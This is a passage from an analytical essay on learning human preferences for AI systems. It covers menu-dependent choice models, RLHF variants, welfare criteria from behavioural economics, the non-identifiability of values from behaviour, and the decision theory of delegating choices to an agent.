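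In one test, Zhang and colleagues used invented market shares for four soft drinks. When a shop sells only Coke and 7-Up, each gets half the sales. When it adds Pepsi, 7-Up keeps its half, Pepsi takes 49% and Coke drops to 1%, because buyers who want a cola almost always prefer Pepsi. The odds of 7-Up over Coke go from 1:1 to 50:1, a change that no fixed scores could reproduce. After training on simulated choices from every possible menu, DeepHalo correctly showed that Pepsi's presence hurts Coke relative to 7-Up.

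As with the salmon and the trout, though, Pepsi's presence doesn't have to make anyone value Coke less. Half the buyers could always rank Pepsi first and Coke second, while the other half always prefer 7-Up.

DeepHalo also predicted real choices better than fixed scores did. In the San Francisco surveys of shopping trips, fixed scores gave the option the traveller took a geometric mean probability of 17.8%. A model that included only the separate effect of each other option raised this to 20.8%, and DeepHalo raised it to 21.7%. Joint effects of more than two other options added almost nothing.

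Some of the gains in other data had nothing to do with menus. For 81,086 trips in London, a simple fixed-score model assigned the chosen option a probability of 42%, the best network whose values didn't depend on the menu assigned it 51%, and DeepHalo assigned it 53%. For hotel bookings on Expedia, the figures were 7.2%, 7.6% and 8.0%. So a developer who compares DeepHalo only with a simple fixed-score model may mistake improvements from better use of the options' features for effects of the menu.

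Zhang and colleagues did not test DeepHalo on AI answers, and a developer who trained it only on pairs would have no evidence about how people choose from larger menus. More fundamentally, DeepHalo reproduces whatever people choose, so it would pick steak for the diner who ordered it because he was flustered.

### Correcting for how people choose

A different approach assumes that a person's values are stable and that menu effects come from the way he estimates them. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues adapt a psychological theory of this kind in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*. In this theory, a person has only a noisy impression of how much he values each option. He also notices, with occasional mistakes, which option is better on each attribute. He combines the two kinds of evidence and picks the option with the highest expected value.

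This can explain why the $1.80 decoy helps the cheap beer. The cheap beer is clearly better than the decoy, which is some evidence that it is a good buy, whereas the better beer has higher quality than the decoy but also costs more.

The learner uses this account to infer which values and error rates would best explain the observed choices. An exact calculation would take too long, so De Peuter and colleagues trained two neural networks on simulated choices to approximate it.

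The method predicted human choices better than a Bradley-Terry model on each of four datasets, lowering the prediction loss by about 1% to 6%. The gain was largest on hotel choices that experimenters had designed to produce context effects. A simpler model, which shifts the weight on each attribute according to the menu's average, did better than the method on two of the four datasets.

One of those two sets contained only pairs of voting districts, which people had compared for compactness. It is surprising that a menu-dependent model should help with pairs, but there is an innocent explanation. Suppose districts have a single attribute, with values x and y, and the weight on it rises with the pair's average. The log odds of choosing the first district are then

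(w + a(x + y)/2)(x − y) = (wx + ax²/2) − (wy + ay²/2)

The right-hand side is the difference between two fixed scores, so a Bradley-Terry model with a curved score would predict the same choices. The real districts had six attributes, and with that many, some context effects have no equivalent Bradley-Terry model. But the better predictions alone don't show that anyone's choices depended on the menu.

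De Peuter and colleagues' method also needs a list of attributes for every option. A hotel has a price and a rating, but a developer would have to decide which attributes to list for an essay.

The assumption that values are stable is a bigger problem. It suits the flustered diner, whose order the method could treat as a mistake. But the guest who leaves the last apple hasn't misjudged it, and the method can only explain her choice as a mistake. DeepHalo would keep the menu effects in both people's choices, while this method would try to explain them as errors. With either method, the developer decides how to treat menu effects before seeing any data.

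### Learning from choices among several responses

Developers can also collect choices from larger menus and train on them directly, instead of splitting them into pairs. Tang and Feng (2025) do this in *Beyond Pairwise* with a method named Ranked Choice Preference Optimization. An annotator picks the best of several responses or ranks the best few. Like direct preference optimisation, the method uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under an assumed rule of choice.

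One of the two rules they try, the multinomial logit, is the logit rule under another name. For rankings, it becomes a Plackett-Luce model that covers only the first few places. Both versions assume IIA, so they can't represent a menu effect even if the data contain one.

Their other rule, Mallows-RMJ, assumes that the responses to a prompt have one underlying ranking, and that each response's chance of winning is a constant fraction of the chance of the one ranked just above it on the menu. It doesn't assume IIA. Suppose a diner ranks salmon first, trout second and steak third, and the fraction is 1/3. He picks salmon 75% of the time when the only other option is steak. Adding trout changes the shares to 69% salmon, 23% trout and 8% steak, which raises the odds of salmon over steak from 3:1 to 9:1.

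Yet steak can never overtake salmon under this rule, whatever the kitchen adds. When a new dish is added, each existing dish keeps its rank or drops by one, and the new dish takes some of the choices, so adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. The rule therefore can't represent decoy effects, the diner who switches to steak, or the customer who wants curry more when the restaurant serves two curries.

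The training data also contained no menu effect that either rule could capture. Tang and Feng used a reward model to score five responses to each prompt, rather than asking people to choose. The model scored each response separately, and they then ranked the responses by score, so no response's score could depend on the other four.

Their results do suggest that splitting rankings into pairs is wasteful. They trained a small Llama model using the logit rule and the top two of five responses. Its answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 40% of the time on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after adjusting for length. When they split the same rankings into pairs, the model won 33% of the time, and training took 11.5 hours instead of 3.5.

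The evidence for Mallows-RMJ is weaker. Trained on the top two responses, it won 53% of the time before the length adjustment, compared with 40% for direct preference optimisation on one pair per prompt. Adjusting for length cut the gap from 12.8 points to 0.7. Mallows-RMJ reached 49% when trained on pairs, so most of the unadjusted gain didn't come from larger menus. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, it led by 4.6 points when GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses, but the two methods were level when GPT-5-mini judged them.

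### Policies that rivals do not beat

A developer can train a model that reads two responses together and predicts which one people prefer, instead of scoring each response separately. Such a model can represent a cycle, because its predictions about A, B and C don't have to fit a single ranking. Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, then searches for a policy whose responses no rival policy would beat on average. It penalises both the policy and its rival for drifting from the starting model. Without those penalties, the solution is a maximal lottery. For the 80% cycle, if the starting model writes A, B and C equally often, the trained policy does too.

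Later versions let one player respond to the other's answer, or add more players. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* replaces the game with repeated revision. If the current response is x, the method draws the next one, y, with a probability proportional to

exp(U(x, y)) × (the starting model's probability of y)

where U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. After many revisions the share of each response settles down, and those shares define the new policy.

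If fixed scores account for people's preferences, and U is the log odds, this method and Nash learning both give the same policy as ordinary RLHF. If fixed scores nearly account for them, the two methods give almost the same policy. The first revision then roughly matches RLHF with a score equal to each response's average advantage over the starting model's responses. Cycles first affect the policy at the second revision, which captures most of their effect.

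But like maximal lotteries, these methods miss the effect of a third response, because U compares only two. If the starting model suggests each dish equally often and U is the log odds, Nash learning and the Markov chain will both suggest pizza half the time to each of the restaurant's two customers, which is right only for the first. To tell the customers apart, the preference model would also need the rest of the menu as input, and training data from menus of three or more dishes.

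### Asking annotators different questions

The most direct way to get such data is to show the same annotator menus of different sizes, for example two answers one day and the same two with a third on another. Ten responses to a prompt give 120 menus of three alone, so a developer could only sample them and would have to rely on features to predict choices from the rest. In one of the datasets that De Peuter and colleagues used, each participant ranked enough sets of three properties for them to fit a model to each person. But because every set was the same size, they couldn't use the data to see what happened when the menu grew.

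A developer can also ask about one feature at a time. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) consider a robot carrying a cup past a stove and a laptop. They introduce a new question, asking a person in which of two scenes the robot better respects one feature, such as distance from the laptop, rather than which scene she prefers, as in an ordinary comparison. She might prefer a scene with an empty mug near the laptop to one with a full mug near it. If she is asked about distance from the stove, and the stove is off in both scenes, she can call the two scenes equal.

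The robot learns from these answers when each feature matters, then uses ordinary comparisons to learn how much the person cares about one feature relative to another. With simulated users, it needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. That count leaves out the 100 or 300 feature questions it had already asked. The test was fair because the alternatives had just as many preliminary questions of their own. Still, needing fewer comparisons helps most if the robot can reuse what it learned.

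Reusing it for other people may not work well. In a study with 12 participants, six wanted the robot to handle sharp utensils near people in broadly the same way, and the other six described five different variations. Still, participants thought the robot captured their preferences better after they had answered questions than before, though they saw little further improvement between 50 and 100 questions.

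"Context" in this work means the robot's surroundings, such as a hot stove, and the researchers didn't test menu effects. But the same kind of question could help compare taking the last apple with taking one of two, which the apple guest's choices can't do. A developer could describe both situations and ask in which one taking an apple is more considerate of others. However, the developer must already suspect that consideration matters to the guest.

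Finally, developers can train annotators to judge the way the reward model assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed people pairs of paths a vehicle could take across a grid, collecting coins and losing a point for every move. One model of their preferences assumes that people favour the path that earns more points. Another assumes that they favour the path that comes closer to the best the vehicle could have done, so it judges a path partly by the moves that were available and not taken. This second model fitted untrained people's choices better.

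The researchers taught ten people to calculate points and ten others to calculate shortfalls, then had each person judge 50 pairs. Both groups' choices moved towards the model they had been taught. Rewards learned from the shortfall group led to near-optimal driving more often than those from an untrained group, but rewards learned from the points group did comparatively poorly. When the researchers repeated the training and then tested people on a different game, only the points training carried over. They suspect that calculating shortfalls tired people out.

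Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their values without changing the values. Their experiments can't really test whether this works, because the researchers told participants beforehand what every coin and move was worth, whereas annotators judging AI answers bring their own values. If a developer trained the apple guest to judge each option as if nothing else were on offer, she would choose the last apple over nothing. Her choices would then be consistent on every menu, but an agent trained on them would take the last apple for her. The same training might help the flustered diner, but a better fit after training doesn't show that the developer is measuring people's values more accurately.

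### Which menu does a deployed answer belong to?

Even a perfect menu-dependent reward model would need the menu as an input. The diner's menu is the card, and the annotator's is the two answers on the screen. An assistant usually shows its user only one answer, out of more possible answers than anyone could list, so it is unclear what the menu should be.

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to check the spelling in a letter to her landlord. The letter has two spelling mistakes and gives the wrong date for the end of her notice period. The assistant could correct only the spelling, correct the spelling and add a sentence about the date, or rewrite the whole letter with the right date and a more persuasive argument.

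The tenant sees only her own draft and whatever the assistant sends back. If those are the menu, each answer should be judged by how much it improves on the draft. The rewritten letter improves on it the most, so it ranks first.

We could instead treat her request as a choice from all the requests she could have made. She asked for a spelling check when she could just as easily have typed "improve this letter", which suggests that she wants her wording left alone. That favours correcting only the spelling. But this approach also treats her silence about the date as a choice, and she couldn't have asked about a mistake she didn't know she had made.

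The menu could also be everything the assistant could have written. Correcting only the spelling then looks negligent, because one more sentence would have warned her about the date. It is like saving one arm when you could save both with no further sacrifice. The rewrite looks intrusive, because that one sentence would have been enough. The best answer on this menu is the corrected spelling with a note about the date.

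Most tenants would probably be happiest with that answer, but using this menu has the odd effect of making an answer's value depend on how capable the assistant is. Correcting only the spelling is good work from a program with no information about tenancies, but a failure from one that could have spotted the wrong date.

Current methods come closest to this last menu, because annotators usually compare responses that the system wrote. The Markov-chain method also starts by comparing each response with the starting model's responses. But these comparisons cover only answers that the system is likely to write. If four sampled answers all miss the date, one that corrects only the spelling will look adequate beside the other three.

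The user's own menu can also grow during a conversation. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* suggests letting a user ask for revisions until she is satisfied. In its example, three people's preferences form a cycle over three answers. If each revision is the answer that most people prefer to the previous one, each person reaches her favourite in two answers on average, compared with three if the system draws each answer independently. By the time she is satisfied, a user has usually seen more than one answer, and she may judge the latest partly by those she rejected.

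## When choices conflict across menus, which of them speak for the person?

Suppose an agent has watched a diner order from every possible menu of salmon, steak and frog legs. He chooses salmon over steak, salmon over frog legs, and steak over frog legs. When offered all three, he chooses steak. The agent can now predict what he will order from each menu, but it can't tell whether he is better off with salmon or steak, because he has chosen each over the other.

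The diner's choices from pairs alone fit the ranking salmon, steak, frog legs, so a reward model trained on them would put salmon first. The agent could instead copy whatever he orders from the current menu. That would suit a diner who learns something about the kitchen from the longer menu, but not one who orders steak because he is flustered.

### Counting only the choices that agree

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious criterion. They count x as better for a person than y if he never chooses y when x is available. Each pair of dishes appears together on two menus, so we can check the diner's orders directly:

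| Dishes compared | Order when only these two are on offer | Order from the full menu | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon and frog legs | Salmon | Steak | Salmon is better |
| Steak and frog legs | Steak | Steak | Steak is better |
| Salmon and steak | Salmon | Steak | No ranking |

An agent using this criterion would never bring him frog legs when it could bring something else, and it could justify bringing either of the other dishes.

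Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices can guide an agent simply because the person made them, so the agent doesn't need a theory of his underlying objectives. Economists usually treat choices as evidence of what a person wants. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion never overrules the person, because nothing on a menu can rank above what he chose from it. It also ranks more pairs than any other criterion with this property. If another criterion never overrules a choice and ranks salmon above frog legs, he must never have chosen frog legs when salmon was available, which is all Bernheim and Rangel require to rank salmon higher.

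The criterion never ranks options in a cycle, provided we know the person's choices from every menu. If we knew only the driver's pairwise choices among the three routes, which form a cycle, the criterion would rank the routes in a cycle too. But she takes the high street over the bridge when only those two are open, and the bridge when all three are, so the criterion leaves those two unranked. Choices from larger menus rule out any other cycle in the same way. If every option in the cycle ranked below another, she could choose none of them from a menu of exactly those options, yet she has to choose one. A developer using the criterion therefore needs choices from larger menus as well as pairs.

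The guest who won't take the last apple is a harder case. She takes nothing when there is one apple and an apple when there are two, so the criterion can't rank an apple against nothing. We could describe her options more fully, but Bernheim and Rangel restrict what the description can include. It can include a car's colour, because a red car is red whoever picks it, but not "the car she picked herself", because that stops being an option once somebody else picks for her.

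The agent may include in its description of the options whether the other guests still have an apple, because that doesn't depend on who picked hers. Her choices then no longer conflict. She prefers an apple that leaves one for the others to nothing, and nothing to the last apple. But the agent could only describe the options this way because it knew what she cared about.

### The same choices from someone who overlooks things

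A person may fail to choose something because he never noticed it. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) assume that people have a fixed ranking and pick the best of the options they notice. They also assume that removing an option a person hasn't noticed doesn't change what he notices. A shopper who reads only the first page of search results satisfies this second assumption, because she sees the same page whether or not a product on page four sells out.

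So if removing an option changes someone's choice, he must have noticed it, and he must like it less than what he chose. Removing frog legs from the full menu changes the diner's order from steak to salmon, so he prefers steak to frog legs. Removing salmon instead changes nothing, because he still orders steak. Nothing else follows from his four choices, and any ranking with steak above frog legs can explain them:

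| Possible ranking, best first | What he must have overlooked |
|---|---|
| Salmon, steak, frog legs | Salmon, when all three were on offer |
| Steak, salmon, frog legs | Steak, when the only other dish was salmon |
| Steak, frog legs, salmon | Steak or frog legs, when the only other dish was salmon |

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion also ranks salmon above frog legs, but Masatlioglu and colleagues can't draw that conclusion, because the diner might not have noticed the frog legs on the two-dish menu. That is unlikely with only two dishes, though a shopper could easily miss one laptop among two hundred.

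The two approaches can also contradict each other. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket with four products, here called granola, muesli, porridge and cornflakes. The shopper likes them in that order, but she visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. The staff put cornflakes and porridge there whenever they are in stock. Muesli and cornflakes come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and granola goes in the first aisle only if space remains after the staff have placed everything else.

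Suppose a shopper prefers muesli to cornflakes, but whenever the shop has cornflakes, the muesli is in the second aisle and she doesn't buy it. If the shop has only those two, she buys cornflakes. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks one option above another if the second is never chosen when the first is available, so it ranks cornflakes above muesli, the opposite of her preference.

Masatlioglu and colleagues infer a shopper's preferences correctly by observing how her choices change as products sell out. When porridge, cornflakes, muesli and granola are all in stock, she buys porridge. When the cornflakes sell out, muesli moves into the first aisle and she switches to it, so she must have noticed the cornflakes and liked them less than porridge. When the porridge sells out too, granola moves into the first aisle and she switches to that, so she must have noticed the porridge when she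 chose muesli and liked it less than muesli. She therefore likes muesli more than cornflakes.

Bernheim and Rangel would handle this case by discarding choices that a person made while mistaken about what was on offer. If we know the shopper never reaches the second aisle, we can keep only the choices she made when everything in stock fitted into the first. In those choices, she takes muesli over porridge and porridge over cornflakes, which matches her real ranking. But an agent can make this correction only if it knows how she shops, which a list of her purchases doesn't include.

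The diner's choices are just as open to interpretation. *Revealed Attention* shows that without assumptions about what people notice, any ranking can fit any choices, since the chosen option may be the only one the person saw. Even with the restriction, the attention model is very flexible. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, show that many other models of choice are equivalent to special cases of it, so a good fit to someone's choices doesn't show that he overlooked anything.

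### Does the cautious criterion leave too much undecided?

The obvious complaint about Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is that it doesn't rank two options when a person's choices between them conflict, which is when an agent needs a ranking. It does rule out bringing the diner frog legs, but that was never in doubt. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion may rank very few options if a person's choices conflict badly. They also prove that it approaches the standard economic ranking as the conflicts become small, so little of that ranking is lost when a person is nearly consistent.

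Noise is a more serious problem for reward models. If the diner absent-mindedly orders frog legs once in a thousand evenings, the criterion no longer ranks salmon above them. Under the logit rule every option has some chance of being chosen, so the criterion ranks nothing if we count everything a person might ever choose. A developer would have to replace "never" with something like "less than one time in twenty" and justify that cutoff.

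Bernheim and Rangel would narrow the gaps by using evidence from outside the choices themselves to discard suspect ones. Suppose someone picks x after hearing the options described and y after reading part of the description. If we learn that he was reading in a dark room, we should trust his choice of x. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. We can say that the visitors don't want to be run over because they choose differently when they are paying attention to the traffic. On this approach, a choice is a mistake if the person was misinformed or inattentive when he made it and chooses differently when better informed. If talk of frog legs stops the second diner from noticing the other dishes, we can set aside his order from the full menu and rank salmon first.

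Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking the diner which of his choices should count only gives us another choice, which could conflict with the others and has no special authority over them. That is true if he only picks one, but he can also explain himself. If he says, "Get me the salmon whatever they read out, because I panic when the list is long", he has told the agent why his orders differ, which is what it needed to know.

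Their defence of respecting choices also works better for a person's own dinner than for preference data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three ways to treat an annotator's judgment: as a guess at what the developers would have said, as evidence of something such as whether an answer is harmful, or as a decision the annotator has the authority to make. The diner has authority over what he eats, but according to Coyne, a lone annotator has none over what an assistant tells other people. Coyne thinks annotators could acquire it as a representative group whose decisions the developers had agreed to accept. So if one annotator's choices conflict, the developer has less reason to avoid overruling her and more reason to ask which of her judgments is accurate.

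### Is there a hidden preference to recover?

Many behavioural economists would go further than discarding a few suspect choices. They would try to work out what the diner would have ordered if he had reasoned perfectly, and treat that as his real preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes a rational agent inside each of us who knows what we want but has to act through a faulty psychological shell. They see no good reason to think such an agent exists.

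One of their examples is a well-known experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median value for the mug was $3.12. Others were given a mug and asked what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. It seems irrational for a mug's value to depend on whether the student already owns it, but it doesn't follow that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

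In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later, and more of them picked an unhealthy one when they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Again, the time of the choice seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but we can't tell from this whether a worker should have had an apple or a Mars bar.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two suppliers sell the same electricity and someone picks the more expensive tariff because the prices are confusing, we can safely say that she would rather have paid less. But we can rank those tariffs by price without asking her anything, and we have no similar way to rank apples and Mars bars for her.

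The beer experiment looks more like the mugs than the tariffs. Suppose a student picks the $2.60 beer from a menu of two, but picks the $1.80 beer when a decoy is added. The choice without the decoy isn't necessarily his real preference, since it was also made from a particular menu. He may never have decided how much extra quality is worth 80 cents, and in that case removing the decoy doesn't uncover a decision he had already made.

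Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees with the conclusion but thinks purification doesn't need an inner agent, because we can understand purified preferences as the ones a person ought to have, given everything she cares about. Even so, there may be no single set of them. Suppose someone is choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one near the countryside. She prefers the small flat after an annoying journey, and the large one after seeing beautiful pictures of nature on the estate agent's wall. Perhaps she ought to settle on a stable preference. But her present desires don't determine how many minutes of commuting a larger flat is worth, so she could prefer either flat without making a mistake.

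This lets us defend the cautious criterion as accurate, which is a better defence than caution. If there is no fact about which flat is better for her, the criterion is correct to leave them unranked, and any ranking would be unfounded. Thoma names Bernheim and Rangel's approach as one that avoids the fallacy. The flustered diner's case is different because his regret when the steak arrives is independent evidence that he wanted the salmon. An agent should look for such evidence before treating a conflict as a mistake, though it may find none.

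### Why behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

A developer can't avoid these judgments just by training a model to infer a person's values and errors together from everything he does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that this can't work without further assumptions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as showing that even a rule that favours simpler explanations can't rule out that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

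The diner's orders show how this can happen. Both of these accounts predict all four of them:

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Score for salmon | 3 | −3 |
| Score for steak | 2 | −2 |
| Score for frog legs | 1 | −1 |
| What he usually orders | The highest-scoring dish | The lowest-scoring dish |
| What he orders when flustered by a longer menu | The second highest | The second lowest |

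An agent that believed the second account would bring him frog legs. We can construct such an alternative to any account of anyone's behaviour by reversing the scores and assuming that the person pursues low ones. More observations won't help, because the two accounts make the same predictions about everything he will ever do. Choosing the simpler account doesn't help either, since the two are almost equally simple. A third account, in which he has no preferences and merely follows a list of four rules, may be even simpler because it has no scores.

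One reply is to build known human biases into the model, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that we may not know all the important ones. Another is to have the model learn a person's biases from data, but the model then needs a limit on what counts as a bias, or it could learn the second account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they decide about as well as their limited time and mental effort allow. This assumption is sensible, has support from psychology, and excludes a diner who is trying to have the worst dinner possible.

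Nobody seriously believed in that diner, though, and resource rationality doesn't settle the harder question of whether to bring salmon or steak. A busy person might reasonably skim a long menu and miss things, or might reasonably use it to judge the kitchen. The proof matters mainly as a general version of Sen's point that something outside the choices has to explain them. An agent can usually get evidence beyond choices by asking the person why he changed his order, or by finding out afterwards whether he enjoyed the steak. It must then assume that he is honest and understands himself fairly well, but that is much safer than assuming something about every error he might make.

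### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system that helps with many different things can't simply be aligned with people's preferences, because preferences change and depend on context. In their view, it should instead meet the standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people affected should negotiate those standards. They would use learned rewards only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off everything they care about on a single scale.

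This helps with the tenant's letter. We don't first have to decide what the menu is to know that a good proofreader corrects the spelling, points out the wrong date and leaves the argument alone.

It also helps with the apple guest. An assistant fetching her fruit could follow the ordinary rule that you don't take the last one, and would be right without any data about her. Another advantage is that the rule exists for the sake of the other guests, who would have a say in a negotiated standard but don't appear in a model of her preferences.

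The man who loves mangoes enough to take the last one, knowing that it is rude, is a harder case. An assistant that always followed the rule would leave the mango there. We could add that a good assistant makes exceptions when something matters enough to the person it is helping, but it then has to find out how much he wants the mango. Similarly, a good assistant should ask the diner whether he would like the steak now that the kitchen looks promising, rather than guess from his past orders. But the standard only tells it to ask, and what it should bring depends on his answer.

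So standards can replace preferences when the menu affects choices because of a norm that most people share. When it affects them for personal reasons, standards guide the agent's behavior while it finds out what the person wants, but the agent still has to work out how to interpret the conflicting choices.

### Do language models find the value behind a choice?

An agent that understood why people make their choices could handle new menus better than one that only copied a pattern. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. A good assistant would look for other doctors who explain things, whatever their specialty.

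Researchers tested nine widely used language models on invented users. A model first read 5, 20 or 40 of a user's choices, all of which linked a value with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose an AI agent that avoided harm and used formal language over one that promoted justice and used informal language. The researchers then swapped the superficial features and asked the model whether the user would pick an agent that avoided harm but used informal language or one that promoted justice but used formal language.

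The models followed the value 30% of the time on average, whereas guessing would give 50%. Every model scored below 50%, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

It isn't clear that all of these answers were wrong. The user's earlier choices fitted both explanations equally well, so the models had to rely on assumptions about what people are like. Someone who cares about both avoiding harm and promoting justice might well prioritize them differently on different days, and it is at least as easy to believe that the user always likes formal language. It is harder to excuse the models' scores, still below 50%, when Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly told them to follow the deeper value.

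The benchmark offered two options in every question, so it doesn't test menu effects, but the same design could. A model could read the apple guest's pairwise choices, which fit both a dislike of apples and consideration for the other guests, and then predict what she takes from a basket with two apples.

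## When is it rational to let an agent choose for you?

A diner may let a friend order for her because he knows things about the kitchen that she doesn't. If she knew his opinion, she could use it to order for herself. Otherwise she has to decide in advance whether to accept whatever he picks. Suppose first that he wants exactly what she wants, they have the same menu, and no dish's value depends on the others.

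### Trusting someone who shares your values

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, argue that deferring to an expert's opinions means preferring to make any decision with his opinions instead of your own. They compare it to giving him power of attorney. The condition this requires is total trust: on learning that the agent expects a quantity to be at least t, the principal also expects it to be at least t. In symbols, for every quantity X and every number t,

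E_principal[X | E_agent(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

It has been proved that a principal expects to do at least as well by delegating as by choosing for herself, in every possible decision, if and only if she totally trusts the agent.

If total trust fails, there is some decision that the diner should not leave to her friend. Suppose that on nights when he expects the steak to be worth at least 7, she expects it to be worth only 6. He has to choose between the steak and a salmon that is certain to be worth 7, and he picks the steak if they tie. He then orders the steak on exactly those nights, and she loses 1 on average each time compared with the salmon. She would do better to order the salmon herself. It is harder to prove the converse, that total trust is enough to make deferring to him rational in every decision.

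Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give an example with two possible states, which we can move to the restaurant. Tonight either the steak is good and the salmon bad, or the reverse, and the diner thinks these equally likely. A good dish is worth 1 and a bad one −1, so either order is worth 0 to her on average. The friend is better informed:

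| Good dish tonight | His confidence that it's the steak | What he expects from steak | What he expects from salmon | His order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 80% | 0.6 | −0.6 | Steak |
| Salmon | 10% | −0.8 | 0.8 | Salmon |

He orders the good dish on both kinds of night, so delegating is worth 1 to her. Total trust also holds. If she learns that he expects at least 0.6 from the steak, she can infer that the steak is good, so she expects 1 from it.

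When she learns that he is 80% confident in the steak, she becomes certain of it. An older principle, Reflection, would instead require her to adopt his 80%. Dorst and colleagues show that nobody can satisfy Reflection while allowing that the expert may be modest, meaning unsure whether his own opinions are the ones to defer to. The friend is modest in this sense because, on a steak night, he gives a 20% chance to a state in which he would hold different opinions.

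The most popular repair, New Reflection, is too permissive. Under New Reflection, you adopt the opinions the expert would have if he learned that he was the expert. Suppose that each night either the steak or the salmon is good, but not both, and that a friend is always 80% confident in the wrong one. New Reflection allows the diner to defer to him, although he orders the wrong dish every night. Total trust does not allow this, because if she learns that he expects a good steak, she should expect a bad one.

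Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the agent's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) distinguishes trusting an expert about one quantity from trusting him about all of them. Most everyday trust is limited in this way. As Dorst and colleagues put it, you defer to the weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. (How accurately agents choose for other people is a question for experiments.)

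An agent's accuracy is a reason to let it choose for you only if one option is better than the others. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, accepts that a good weather app leads to better decisions about umbrellas. But he thinks some options are on a par, meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equally good. His example is a choice between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. An AI system can help someone think about what she wants to commit to, but it has no better estimate of which career is worth more, so she can't justify delegating the choice on grounds of accuracy. Past choices may not reveal that options were on a par. Someone who commits to tennis over a sport that is on a par with it will keep choosing tennis, just as if she had always preferred it.

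### When the agent wants something different

People often delegate to agents who don't share their values. Herrmann and colleagues mention financial advisers, who charge fees their clients would rather not pay, and doctors, who spend less time on each patient than the patient would like.

They prove that delegating every decision to such an agent is rational only under a strong condition. The agent must prefer one act to another whenever the principal would do so after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. It follows that whenever the agent thinks one event more probable than another, the principal must think it at least as probable after learning this about the agent. The principal and the agent needn't agree beforehand. The diner may want the steak now, so long as she would prefer the salmon after learning that her friend favours it.

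The condition is so strong because a single disagreement is enough to construct a decision in which the agent can only do harm. Suppose the diner would want the duck if she learned all of her friend's beliefs and tastes, but he would order the trout. We can then offer him two plans that lead to the same dish unless he has exactly those beliefs and tastes, in which case one gives her duck and the other trout. He would then pick the trout plan, and his choice makes no difference in any other case, so she should choose for herself.

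This construction assumes that any two acts can be combined into a plan of the form "this if it rains, that otherwise", and that an indifferent agent might choose either way. It also assumes that the agent is certain of his own beliefs and values, which excludes the modest friend from the first example. Dorst and colleagues note that if such an agent shares the principal's values, total trust reduces to Reflection, so she would have to adopt his opinions exactly.

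Herrmann and colleagues think the theorem helps explain why full automation might be inadvisable even with capable AI systems. That is reasonable, but the theorem's "every decision" includes plans that nobody would ever be offered. Most people who use an agent need to know whether to delegate a certain kind of decision, and delegating one kind takes much less agreement than delegating them all.

In their rain example, a bet costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will say either 60% or 40%. She believes he is badly underconfident, and that it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%. He accepts the bet whenever his own probability is higher than x.

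| Price of the bet | She decides alone | He decides | She hears his forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Each figure is her average winnings. Delegating is never worse than deciding alone at any price, and it is better when the price is between 0.40 and 0.60. Yet they would still disagree about some bets. At a price of 0.90, if he says 60%, she would want to accept and he would refuse. The last column shows that she does better to ask than to delegate when she can hear his opinion and knows how to interpret it.

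Both of them want to win money, so they disagree about probabilities (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026, published version). Another of their examples involves different values. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she would open it. Before deciding, Bob learns one of the two values that aren't in the box. But opening the box also gives him a private bonus of 4 or a private penalty of 3, with equal probability.

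With the bonus, Bob always opens the box, so he doesn't use his information and Alice averages 2. With the penalty, he opens it only after ruling out the −5, and she averages 1.83. Delegating is therefore worth 1.92 to her, slightly less than choosing for herself. If Bob had no private interest, he would open the box after ruling out either the −5 or the 3, and delegating would be worth 2.33. His information is worth 0.33 to Alice, and his private interest reduces the value of delegating by 0.42.

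If Bob's private bonus or penalty were below 1, he would make the same decisions in this case as someone who shared Alice's values, so she should delegate. He would still fail the condition for delegating every decision, because a bonus or penalty of half a unit would change his choice with some other boxes.

### An agent with more options

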